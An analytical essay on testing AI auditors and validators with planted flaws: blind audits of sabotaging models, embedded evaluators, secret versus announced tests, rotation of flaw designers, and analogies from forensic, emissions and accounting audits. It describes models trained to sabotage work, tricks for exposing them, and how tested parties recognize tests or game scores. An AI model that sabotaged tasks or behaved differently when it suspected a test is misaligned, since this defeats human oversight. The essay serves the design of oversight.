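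The audit was blind, so Bowman wasn't told which of the five models were saboteurs. But he knew what kind of flaw to look for, because his task was to classify each model as a saboteur or benign. The automated auditor Petri first produced about 2,100 test conversations, using the same settings as in a real audit, and Bowman had two hours to examine the results. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. Petri's scores and summary exposed only one saboteur. Bowman found the other two by reading the conversations Petri had rated most concerning.

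One company chose the flaws, built the models, supplied the auditor and judged the result, which it then used as evidence that its own audits work. That is a concern even though nothing suggests that anyone leaked the answers to Bowman. The researchers did publish results that count against the audit, including Petri's failure to expose two saboteurs, and said that the models were easier to catch because they sabotaged work unrelated to Anthropic. These disclosures make the study more credible, but an outside referee would have had less reason to want the audit to succeed.

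Shared methods are harder to deal with. All the saboteurs came from one internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote the examples of sabotage used to train them and judged whether the training had worked. If that version tends to overlook certain kinds of sabotage, the designers may fail to plant or notice them, and an auditing agent built on a related model could miss them too.

Some of the incriminating statements came from prefilling a model's reply or reading its private reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues warn that these tricks may work only on models trained by methods like theirs. An auditor who knows a company's usual planting methods could therefore try those tricks first, without seeing the answer key. The result in this case probably didn't depend on the tricks, because Bowman also found explicit acts of sabotage by all three saboteurs.

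The earlier game that Marks and colleagues described was also in-house, run by Anthropic's alignment and interpretability teams. Such games are a sensible way to develop auditing methods, since colleagues can share models and sensitive data, but they are a poor basis for choosing an audit firm because a client can't tell how much the two sides' common background helped.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

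AI companies have recently begun giving outside evaluators desks in their offices. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it expects evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR will publish its results. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

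Redaction has already limited what outsiders can check. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers advance faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

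METR had the same right to disclose redactions in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. So METR could publish an unwelcome judgment, although readers could not check all of its reasoning.

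Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. In September 2026, before Anthropic announced the new access, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic if it followed the independence rules for accountants. The disclosure is evidence of a shared background and makes casual leaks easier to imagine, but it isn't evidence that any have happened or that METR's staff overlook the same flaws as Anthropic's.

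OpenAI's evaluators have more limited assignments. In September 2026, the company published principles for outside safety assessors that give it time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November, it announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods, dispute resolution and publication.

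Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project in which Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Apollo and OpenAI had already done joint research, including tests of OpenAI's training against scheming. That experience should help Apollo's evaluators understand OpenAI's models, but it also means the two sides share more ideas.

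OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of that promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but he welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work.

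These evaluators' job is to audit companies, and their access would complicate any attempt to measure their catch rates with planted flaws. An evaluator with an employee's access can examine training records and talk to the people who made a model, which helps in finding real flaws. But if a company plants a flaw in one of its own models, the evaluator may find the answer in those records or learn it from an employee who sits nearby. The company would have to hide the records, which could reveal the test, or have an outside party make the flawed model elsewhere.

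### Which safeguards address which channel

There is no public record of collusion in a planted-flaw test of AI validators. This is weak evidence that collusion would be rare once money depends on the results, because there have been few such tests, mostly run by researchers with no contract to win. The leaks at Y-12 and KPMG were also discovered by luck or because a result looked too good, so similar leaks elsewhere may have gone unnoticed.

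| Safeguard | Channel it mainly addresses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know list | Advance leaks | Someone on the list forwards the test, as at Y-12 in 2012 |
| Cooling-off period | Staff who change sides | Someone who has not left yet passes on information, as Wada did |
| Duty to disclose conflicts | Staff who change sides, common employers | The disclosure comes after the leak, as Holder's did |
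| Outside referee | Common employers | The referee can't enforce the separation, as with Wackenhut |

A need-to-know list works best if it is short and each person on it learns only what their job requires, as late as possible. People arranging computing time for an AI test need to know its date and size, but not what flaws were planted. Testers can also make a leak less useful. KPMG now locks its audit files within two business days of issuing a report, which leaves little time to revise them if a list of inspections gets out. Testers could similarly require AI validators to submit a final report on every job before telling them which jobs were tests.

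The SEC's order against KPMG bars the independent consultant who checks the firm's reforms from working for it in any professional capacity during the assignment and for two years afterwards. A similar cooling-off period could apply to designers of AI tests, but a fixed period may be too short if testers keep using the same flaws. Testers could also retire the flaws that a departing designer knew, which would protect the next test even if the designer disclosed them.

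Disclosure must come early to be useful. The regulator's ethics rules already prohibited Holder from sharing confidential information, and they still bound her and Sweet after they left. If she had been required to report the first conversation about a job, her employer could have cut off her access before Sweet asked for the document. Friendships and shared offices are harder to regulate, but disclosing them still lets a tester assign someone else to the most sensitive work.

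An outside referee can address the problem of a common employer by choosing the flaws, holding the answer key and judging the reports. The referee also needs a contract that lets it check that staff are kept separate and cancel a result. The NRC had no such contract with Wackenhut. Someone other than the tested firm should decide whether to publish the score.

None of these measures deals with blind spots that come from shared training. A referee from the same field may approve a set of flaws without noticing what is missing, and designers can't disclose a blind spot they don't know they have. To cover these gaps, some of the flaws would have to come from people or programs trained elsewhere.

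## Tests that validators are not told about

A validator can prepare for a test, or work harder on it, only if it knows something about the test in advance. A tester can keep four facts secret:

- That tests exist at all. Liu and Yang never told GPT-6 Astra that anyone had planted a flaw.
- When the tests take place, which a leaked inspection schedule would reveal.
- Which job is the test. Medical laboratories know which samples come from a proficiency program, but an unannounced test looks like any other job.
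- Which flaw families the test contains. The blue teams in the game that Marks and colleagues described knew they were in an exercise, but not what the red team had planted.

Hiding which job is the test keeps a validator from taking special care over it, and hiding which families of flaws are planted makes it harder to specialize in finding them. Hiding that tests exist at all gives the most realistic view of how a validator ordinarily works, but it can't make the validator more careful, because the validator doesn't know it might be tested.

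### When to announce what a test contains

Keeping the contents of tests secret can backfire if there are few tests, as Lazear showed in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004). His model starts with $Z$ miles of road and $G$ police officers, each of whom can patrol one mile. A driver gains $V$ from speeding on a mile and pays a fine $K$ if an officer is there.

Drivers who don't know where the officers are expect to pay $KG/Z$ for each mile of speeding. They speed everywhere if this is less than $V$ and nowhere if it is more. If the police announce their positions, drivers slow down on the $G$ patrolled miles, provided the fine exceeds the gain, and speed on the rest. Announcing therefore prevents more speeding when

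$$\frac{KG}{Z} < V < K$$

and secrecy prevents more once the number of officers exceeds $VZ/K$.

For validators, flaw families replace the miles and planted flaws replace the officers. $V$ is the effort a validator saves by not searching a family, and $K$ is the penalty for missing a planted flaw. Suppose there are 20 families, $V = 20$ and $K = 100$. If the tester secretly plants five flaws, each in a different family, the expected penalty for neglecting a family is $100 \times 5/20 = 25$. This exceeds $V$, so the validator searches every family. With four flaws, the expected penalty equals $V$. With three, it is only 15, so the validator searches none, whereas announcing the three families would at least get those searched.

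In a more general version of Lazear's model, the tester can compromise by naming a pool of flaw families without saying which ones it will use. If the three flaws come from a pool of 14 families, the expected loss for each family is about 21, and the validator searches all 14.

| Planted flaws | Families searched if the tester announces nothing | Families searched if it announces the exact ones | Families searched if it announces the best pool |
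|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 |

Lazear gives a real example of such a pool. Before the July 4 weekend in 2004, the California Highway Patrol announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80. An AI tester could fill its pool with the flaw families that would do the most harm.

Search costs also differ between families. If failures late in long tasks cost 60 to search for, a validator won't look for them when its expected loss from five secret flaws is 25, but it will when it knows they will be tested, because the penalty for a miss is 100. Lazear therefore recommends announcing difficult material and being vaguer about easy material. The published version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006), recommends exact requirements for people who find learning hard and a looser standard for more able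 people. By that reasoning, a new audit firm may need a list of what will be tested, while an experienced one with good tools may need to know only that anything could be tested.

### Where the model fails for validators

In the example, a search always finds the planted flaw. If it succeeds only 80% of the time, searching saves only 80% of the expected loss. Five secret flaws would then justify spending exactly 20 per family, so the tester needs a sixth to be sure of any effect. The tests are weakened more if the validator can recognize some of them. If it recognizes two of the five, the other three leave an expected loss of 15 on jobs that look ordinary, and it goes back to searching none of the families on those jobs.

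A tester with few tests could compensate by raising the penalty. But Lazear expects people to try harder to find out what a test contains when the stakes rise, so a larger penalty also makes leaks more valuable. He assumes that the effort needed to learn each item doesn't depend on the others. An AI agent that can look for many families of flaws with the same tools would need less effort, which favours secrecy.

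The example also assumes that a validator cares only about planted flaws. Suppose that neglecting a family carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a real incident that would cost the validator 8,000 in lawsuits and lost business. The expected loss is 8, so the net cost of searching a family falls from 20 to 12. Three secret flaws are now enough to get all 20 families searched, while announcing them would get only three searched. Professional pride has the same effect as fear of an incident. Lazear similarly concludes that teachers who want to teach well need only a slight chance of being checked. If pride and fear together outweigh the full cost of searching, the validator searches every family anyway, and the tests only measure how well it searches.

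Measurement is the main reason to test validators, but Lazear deliberately leaves it out of his model. A client who sees results for three announced families learns nothing about the other 17. Lazear describes a similar conflict in tax collection, where there are too few auditors to deter cheating. Announcing which items they will check makes people more honest, but secrecy brings in more money because cheats pay fines. A tester with three flaws to plant must either announce their families, which gets those three searched, or keep them secret and find out that the validator searches none.

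### Blind cases at a crime laboratory

The best record of secret tests comes from the Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how its quality staff have mixed invented cases into the analysts' work since September 2015. The analysts know about the programme but not which cases are invented. Each invented case has a fictitious suspect and a case number from the police records system. The evidence passes through the police property room like real evidence, and the request for analysis carries the name of a real officer who has agreed to this.

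Some of the cases are clean. According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*, 89 of the 317 blind blood samples that the laboratory submitted up to July 2018 contained no alcohol.

By the end of 2018, the laboratory had submitted 973 cases and completed 901. In 40 of the completed cases, firearms examiners knew they were checking a colleague's conclusion but did not see what it was. In the other 861, an analyst could have spotted a hidden test.

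| Type of work | Blind cases completed | Cases that analysts spotted |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 (3%) |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 (11%) |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 (1%) |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 (9%) |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| DNA, digital devices, audio and video | 30 | 0 |
| All | 861 | 51 (6%) |

Small details gave the tests away. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. Two analysts sitting near each other received portions of the same drug sample and noticed that their readings were almost identical. One firearms examiner correctly guessed that a gun was part of a test because it "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. The quality staff began writing messily or with the wrong hand, sent similar samples to analysts who sat apart, and obtained guns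 and drugs that the police had been about to destroy.

Analysts who spot a blind case get a Starbucks gift card, and those who wrongly call a real case a test pay a dollar. The reward encourages analysts to report what gave a test away, but Hundl and colleagues say it also made them hyperaware of the programme. The paper doesn't report how often analysts mistook real cases for tests. Even if they never did, a 6% recognition rate would inflate scores only slightly, by about three percentage points for the firm described earlier, which finds 90% of flaws when it suspects a test and 40% otherwise.

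### What counts as an error

Hundl and colleagues report that all 861 completed cases were satisfactory. That result would put the failure rate below about 0.35% with 95% confidence if the cases were alike, but they weren't. The judging rules were also lenient in places. A fingerprint-processing case could pass without yielding any prints if the analyst had used the right techniques. When an analyst in another case captured only part of some text messages, the laboratory rewrote its instructions but didn't record a failure.

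One unexpected result arose because quality staff had accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine. The analyst correctly reported both drugs, although the answer key listed only cocaine.

Scores for the firearms section depend even more on the rules. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, examined 51 blind cases that the section reported between December 2015 and June 2021. Examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun had fired them. They never declared a false match or wrongly ruled one out, but they often gave no definite answer:

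| What was true | Comparisons | Correct answer | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 267 (69%) | 119 (31%) |
| Different guns | 143 | 37 (26%) | 106 (74%) |

The examiners found 69% of the matches if inconclusive answers count as misses, and made no errors if they don't. Neuman and colleagues don't count them, because damaged or poorly marked bullets may not support a firm answer. They also deliberately chose difficult items, so the rates may not reflect ordinary casework. An AI validator could similarly protect its record by writing that it "could not rule out" a flaw. The tester needs to decide before the test how to score such answers, and could report them separately.

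The Houston results show that a laboratory can hide tests well for years. Neither study compares the same analysts on open and blind cases, however, so the results don't show whether hiding tests changes the scores. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 US study that sent laboratories both kinds of sample. Missed findings and false findings were both more common on the blind samples, as one would expect if people take more care when they know they are being tested.

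Supplies for the programme cost about $30,000 in 2018, close to the $28,000 that the laboratory spent on open proficiency tests. The $30,000 excludes labour, which Hundl and colleagues put at two or more full-time staff. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, reports that the Houston programme needed no substantial budget increase, but adds that small laboratories without a quality division would struggle to copy it. The article also describes case managers as essential. They stand between analysts and the people who request tests, so an analyst rarely has a reason to phone the officer named on the form.

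The laboratory has continued the programme. It submitted about 360 cases in 2025, including blind checks of colleagues' conclusions, according to Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026). The *Board Packet 05.08.26* (2026) lists another 57 for March and April 2026.

### Re-checking auditors in Gujarat

Testers can also check a validator's real work afterward, without planting flaws. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have outside auditors measure their pollution, but they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

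They then ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A summary from 3ie, a nonprofit that supports evaluations of development programmes, gives the design. In a randomly chosen group of 233 plants, auditors worked under new rules:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- An independent agency repeated a random sample of their measurements, usually within a few weeks.
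- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the new rules, auditors reported more truthfully and plants cut their pollution. But random re-checks were introduced together with random assignment and central payment, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Auditors who no longer depend on the plant for business might report honestly without any re-checks, and re-checks might do little if the plant can still dismiss the auditor. Only the bonus started later, and comparing the two years would mix its effect with that of anything else that changed.

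If a second validator re-checked a random sample of an AI validator's real jobs, it would encounter real flaws in their real proportions, which designers of planted flaws can only guess at. But most AI flaws, unlike pollution, have no correct reading to check against. If the second validator finds nothing, both may have missed the same flaw. If the two disagree, someone still has to determine which is right. With a planted flaw, the tester already knows the answer, but the test requires some deception.

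### How to test an AI validator without warning

There appears to be no public report of an unannounced test of an AI evaluation firm. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for independent oversight of auditors, and a body with that job could run such tests. It would need to take roughly these steps:

1. **Get consent in advance.** The validator signs a contract, or accepts a condition of its licence, that allows a stated number of unannounced tests over several years. The contract says who may see the results, how the validator can appeal, and that it will receive its normal fee. The validator then knows that tests exist, which they need for any deterrent effect, but not when they will come.

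2. **Find a cooperating developer.** The job has to come from a company that would plausibly buy an audit. The tester should pay for it and use several developers over time, because a company that only ever sends tests soon becomes a warning sign.

3. **Plant the flaw in a version that nobody uses.** Designers should work on a copy of an unreleased model and keep it away from customers. If the model is already public, the validator can compare its copy with the public version and look for the flaw in the differences. The designers also need to confirm that the flaw works and that they haven't added others by accident.

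4. **Make the engagement plausible.** The price, deadline, documents and access should match those of a normal job. Real working files help. Research fellows at Anthropic had a related problem with Petri, whose artificial test conversations can make a model realize that it is under test. When they gave Petri real instructions, tool definitions and code, its score for realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for reward hacking, which is cheating to get a high score on a task. That is a large improvement, but it concerns the model under audit, and an experienced auditor may notice different details.

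5. **Tell very few people.** The tester, the referee, an executive at the developer and the engineers who plant the flaw need to know. So does the developer's contact person, who will have to answer the validator's questions. In Houston, quality staff tell an officer whose name is on an invented case, so that he doesn't expose the test by saying he has never heard of it. Nobody at the validator should know, including its managers, because they assign staff to the job.

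6. **Contain the finding.** A validator that discovers a dangerous flaw may feel obliged to warn a regulator or the public. All its contracts, for tests and real jobs alike, should therefore send urgent findings first to a duty officer outside both companies. This officer holds a sealed list of tests and must answer within a day. If the job is on the list, the officer stops the planted finding from going further but passes on any real flaws that the validator found. If it isn't, the warning goes ahead at once. The regulator should hold a copy of the list in case someone bypasses the officer.

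7. **Score the report, then disclose the test.** The referee should judge the final report before anyone tells the validator. On every job, real or not, the lead auditor should also record a sealed estimate of the probability that it is a test. Comparing those estimates shows how often the validator suspects tests and how often it wrongly suspects real jobs.

Houston's staff also limit where their mock evidence goes. They keep mock bullets out of the national ballistics database. They present mock fingerprint cases as burglaries or other nonviolent crimes, because the laboratory's rules send prints from those crimes only to a local database.

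Sealed estimates seem better than Houston's gift cards for AI validators, because a prize for spotting tests would reward a firm for studying the signs that a flaw was planted. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends adding canary data to evaluation sets. This is distinctive content that later reveals whether a model has trained on the sets. In an unannounced test, the canary would have to look like ordinary data, or it could give the test away.

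### Money, trust and false alarms

AI audits are far more expensive than kits with three tubes of blood, and far fewer are done. Houston aimed to make blind cases about 5% of its work. At that rate, an evaluation firm with 20 jobs a year would get one blind test a year, or five in five years. If each test had one planted flaw, a firm that finds half of all flaws would still catch at least four of the five about 19% of the time, while a firm that finds 80% would catch three or fewer about 26% of the time. Planting several flaws in each system would produce more data, but a system with many serious flaws might look suspicious.

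Rare tests can deter carelessness only if the penalty for missing a flaw is large. If one job in 20 is a test, the penalty has to be more than 20 times what the validator saves by doing a job carelessly, even if careless work always misses the flaw. If carelessness saves $50,000 per job (an invented figure), the penalty has to exceed $1 million. Losing a licence could cost a firm that much, but revoking one over a single missed flaw would be hard to justify.

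Pooling results across firms makes better use of the money. Suppose ten firms each face five announced flaws and five unannounced ones of similar difficulty. If together they catch 90% of the announced flaws and 40% of the unannounced ones, the difference is far too large to be chance, though a drop from 90% to 80% could easily be. A small programme can therefore show whether announced tests badly overstate the quality of ordinary work across the industry, even though it can't rank the firms.

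The effect on trust is harder to estimate. Staff may resent spending weeks on an invented job, although prior consent and full pay should reduce this. Hundl and colleagues credit much of Houston's success to managers who championed the programme and analysts who took an active part. A more serious danger is that auditors who know about the tests will dismiss a real, alarming flaw as planted. Validators need a firm rule to treat every finding as real until the duty officer says otherwise.

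The duty officer's check also delays real warnings by up to a day, which could matter if a dangerous system is already in use. Skipping unannounced tests may be safer for systems the public can already reach, because warnings would then need no check. The developer's engineers, if they don't know about the test, may also spend days investigating the planted flaw and any false alarms in the report. That burden could be considerable, since GPT-6 Astra reported problems in most of its runs on clean models.

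Unannounced tests are easiest to justify for validators whose approval decides whether a powerful system may be released, because their ordinary work matters most and they have the strongest incentive to look good when tested. For a firm that advises on low-risk products, announced tests and occasional re-checks are probably enough. But even when tests are unannounced, the validator learns from each debriefing which flaws the designers chose to plant. If the same people design the next test, the validator can prepare for the kinds of flaws they tend to plant without knowing which job will contain them.

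## Rotating the designers and the kinds of flaw

A debriefing helps a validator less if the next test is different. The tester can change four things, and each change blocks a different way of raising the catch rate.

| What the tester changes | What this works against | What a validator can still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| The individual test system | Recognizing a repeated case or looking up an old answer | Flaws and planting methods that carry over to the new systems |
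| The planting method | Marks of planting, and tools tuned to one method | Knowing which harms to look for |
| The flaw family | Specialization | Marks left by the usual planting method |
| The designers | Knowledge of one team's habits, and that team's blind spots | Anything the new team does in the same way |

Changing only one of the three (designers, flaw families or planting methods) leaves gaps. In Rode0day, old shortcuts kept working on each month's new bugs because the planting methods hardly changed. Old shortcuts can also keep working on new flaw families if the methods stay the same. Changing the designers has the least predictable effect, because new designers may bring new families and methods or repeat what the last team did.

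### Cars that inspectors ought to fail

A US rule first issued in 1992 applies rotation to vehicle emission inspections. In states such as Georgia, private garages do the inspecting, and a garage that passes a dirty car pleases its customer. The rule (40 CFR 51.363, *Quality assurance*) therefore requires states to send undercover auditors to garages in cars set to fail. The minimum number of visits depends on the number of inspectors, though not every inspector has to be visited. A garage that also does repairs must get at least one visit a year, and if the car fails the tailpipe test, the auditor buys the repairs and has the car tested again.

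The rule has several provisions on variety and secrecy:

- The cars must cover the range of vehicle technology in the programme and "a full range of introduced malfunctions".
- States need enough cars and auditors to rotate both frequently, so that garage staff don't detect them.
- State staff must have access to any online inspection database, so that they can create and maintain records for the cars.
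- Someone must audit the auditors at least once a year.
- States must describe their quality checks in their public plans, but they can leave out details that would hamper enforcement.

This amounts to rotating the test systems and using many flaw families. The undercover auditors are the people the garage meets, so their closest counterpart in AI is the developer who hands over a flawed model, not the designer of the flaw. The rule doesn't require states to rotate the people who choose the malfunctions.

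Georgia's figures show what a state does in practice, and come from the Georgia Enhanced I/M Program's *2019 Annual Operations Report* and the Georgia Environmental Protection Division (EPD)'s *2022 Annual Operations Report*.

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Undercover cars | 18 | 10 |
| Undercover auditors | 11 | 8 |
| Full-year stations that received a covert audit | 691 of 716 | 558 of 582 |
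| Such stations per undercover car | 38 | 56 |
| Inspectors suspended or stripped of a licence after covert audits | 4 | 2 |

Georgia covered nearly all of its stations. The ones it left out served vehicle fleets or car dealers, where an undercover customer would presumably stand out. The 2019 report lists seven kinds of planted fault, including a failing fuel cap and a fault in the catalytic converter check, as well as a category for cars with no fault. The contractor that runs the programme evaluated its field auditors every month, and state staff re-checked some of their audits at random and found no significant problems.

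Rotation looks weaker in 2022 because the ten cars also had to cover 207 stations that were open for only part of the year. Each car visited about 76 stations on average. A garage would rarely see the same car twice, but garages that shared licence plate numbers could soon list the test cars, much as the crowd workers' browser add-on listed planted questions.

The few penalties don't show how often inspectors missed a fault. Georgia had 4,178 licensed inspectors in 2019 and 3,271 in 2022. Most of them may have done honest work, or some may have recognized the test cars. A better measure is how often a car set to fail gets a certificate anyway. The eCFR rules require states to report these false passes for each type of test.

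Tests that find a low rate of false passes could still miss some fraud. In 2010, the Los Angeles Times' *'Widespread fraud' in California's smog test program* reported on surprise inspections of 6,000 older cars, after which officials cracked down on dishonest stations. Some inspectors had put the probe in a clean car's tailpipe and given the certificate to a dirty one. Officials said undercover work had shown that this was common. But a careful cheat might do it only for regular customers, and frequently rotated undercover drivers are always strangers. An AI audit firm could likewise be strict with new clients and lenient with those that renew every year. To detect that, some tests would have to come from long-standing clients.

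It is also hard to tell how much the inspections achieve. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Collecting Additional Performance Data from States* (2018) found that nine of the 22 states required to evaluate their programmes every two years had not done so, and five had relied on computer models instead of measured emissions. The California Bureau of Automotive Repair and the state's air regulator estimate that California's programme could have cut pollution by another 48 tons a day in 2023 if every station had worked as well as the high-performing ones. The federal rule is a useful list of what to vary, but its record can't show how much the variation helps, because none of these sources compares frequent with infrequent rotation.

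The inspector general also gives an example of what a fixed test procedure can miss. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency alleged that Volkswagen had installed software that detected an official emissions test and made the car run cleanly during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted pollution. Roadside sensors in Colorado had recorded the anomaly before the study that first alerted the agency, but nobody recognized it until later, which shows that a second way of measuring helps only if someone compares the results.

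### What a falling score can show

Rotation also gives the tester a way to measure specialization. Let $f$ be the share of planted flaws that come from families the validator has met before, $a$ its catch rate on those flaws, and $b$ its catch rate on flaws from new families. Then

$$\text{score} = f\,a + (1-f)\,b$$

Suppose $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.5$. If 80% of the flaws are familiar, the validator scores 0.82. If the tester rotates most of the families and only 20% are familiar, it scores 0.58. The validator is as good as before, but a client who sees only the two scores would think it had become much worse. The tester should therefore publish $a$ and $b$ separately. The gap between them, here 40 points, indicates specialization.

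Measuring the gap takes more flaws than most AI tests contain. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the usual normal approximation gives the number of flaws needed in each group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[a(1-a) + b(1-b)\right]}{(a-b)^2}$$

The tester needs about 17 familiar flaws and 17 new ones to detect a drop in the validator's catch rate from 90% on familiar flaws to 50% on new ones. To detect a drop from 90% to 75%, it needs about 97 of each. The smaller drop would still matter to a client, since the validator would miss a quarter of the new flaws instead of a tenth.

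A handful of models is too few to settle whether a validator does better on familiar kinds of flaw than on new ones. If a validator catches 90% of familiar flaws and 50% of new ones, a test with five of each would show a statistically significant gap only about 12% of the time. If it catches 70% of both kinds, it would still catch at least two more familiar flaws than new ones about 15% of the time, by luck. Marks and colleagues' audit game had one flawed model, and Treutlein and colleagues had three saboteurs.

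Rerunning the same models adds little if the results always agree, as they did in Liu and Yang's study. Counting several models with the same behaviour separately can also overstate the sample size. AuditBench's 14 behaviours would make only two groups of seven. If all 17 new flaws belonged to one family, the result might apply only to that family.

A gap may also arise simply because the new flaws are harder. To address this, designers could build ten families of flaws and randomly choose five for practice sets and debriefings, keeping the other five secret. The two groups would then differ in difficulty only by chance, although with so few families the difference could still be large.

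Another remedy is to give the same flaws to a comparison validator that has not practised on either group, and subtract its gap between the groups from the first validator's gap. This reduces statistical power. If the comparison validator finds 70% of the flaws in each group and its results are independent of the first validator's, the test needs about 38 flaws per group instead of 17.

Testers can also find out which kind of familiarity a validator relies on by varying families and planting methods separately. Suppose a validator has these catch rates (invented figures):

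| | Familiar planting method | New planting method |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar flaw family | 90% | 55% |
| New flaw family | 85% | 50% |

This validator handles new harms well, but its performance depends heavily on how designers plant them. Rotating only the families would make it look generally capable. About 12 flaws in each of the four combinations would be enough to detect the 35-point difference between planting methods, because that comparison uses all 48 flaws, but too few to detect the five-point difference between families.

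Once validators learn the answers, a new family of flaws belongs in the familiar group, and staff may tell colleagues at other firms about it. A tester can use one set of new flaws for every firm by testing all the firms in the same few weeks and debriefing them only after the last one has reported.

### Outside testers for banks and new partners for audits

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) provides for threat-led penetration testing of financial firms, in which testers imitate real attackers. A firm that uses its own employees as testers must bring in external ones every three tests, according to the text of the act in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*. Banks that regulators classify as significant must always use external testers.

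According to a recital to the act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, lawmakers wanted firms to be able to use their existing expertise, provided that supervisors approve and the testers have no conflict of interest. The supplier of threat intelligence (information about likely attackers and their methods) must always come from outside the firm.

That last condition is useful for AI testing because it separates choosing the attack from carrying it out. An outside group could choose the flaw families while the employer's permanent engineers plant them, so the employer's habits would have less influence over what the test contains. But the rule allows two internal tests in a row, and staff who attack their own employer may share its blind spots both times. The rule's existence also doesn't show that external testers find more.

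Researchers have measured the effects of rotation in accounting, where US rules limit how many years in a row a partner can lead a public company's audit. The limit is meant to bring in a partner who will notice what the old one had stopped questioning, but the new partner may know less about the client.

In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied the US audit regulator's data for 2008 to 2014. They found that, on average, audit quality didn't decline the longer a partner stayed, and a new partner's fresh look brought little benefit. According to CPA Practice Advisor, the sample covered 3,300 clients and 2,385 mandatory rotations, which makes it far larger than any test of AI validators.

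Some results are more favourable to rotation. Audit hours rose and fees fell after a mandatory change of partner, though both trends later reversed. Effects on audit quality were more likely to appear when several team members changed together, but the handover was also more disruptive.

Changing the partner alone may have done so little because audit firms prepare for it. They know when a rotation is due, and the incoming partner often shadows the outgoing one beforehand, as Gipper told CFO Dive. Shadowing protects the client from mistakes, but it probably also passes on the old partner's assumptions. The firm and its methods also stay the same.

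The comparison with AI tests is loose, because accounting rotates the examiner and these tests would rotate the people who set the problem. It still suggests that replacing the head of a design team will change little if the staff and tools stay the same. Testers should also be wary of copying the handover between auditors. An auditor needs to know the client's history, but a new designer who learns the job from the old one may pick up the habits that rotation is meant to remove. The departing team can pass on safety rules and lists of flaws to avoid without training its successors.

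### Comparing scores across years

The more a tester changes the designers and the kinds of flaw, the harder it is to compare this year's score with last year's. If a firm's catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, the firm may have become worse at finding flaws, or the flaws may have become harder to find. Exam boards have the same problem when they replace their questions, and they often repeat a few so that they can compare results across years.

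AI testers could likewise repeat a few planted flaws. If the firm does equally well on the repeated flaws in both years, the new ones were probably harder. But a few repeats give only a rough answer. For a firm that finds 80% of flaws, the change in its catch rate on ten repeated flaws has a 95% margin of error of about 35 percentage points. Averaging over ten such firms would reduce the margin to about 11 points, if their results are independent.

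Validators are also most likely to recognize repeated flaws. Suppose the firms' true detection rate is 70% in both years, but in the second year they recognize some of the repeated flaws and so catch 90% of the repeats. A tester who trusts the repeats will conclude that the firms improved by 20 points. Since the firms still catch only 70% of the new flaws, the tester will also conclude that the new flaws are 20 points harder and will raise every firm's score to compensate. The official scores will then show an improvement that came only from leaked answers.

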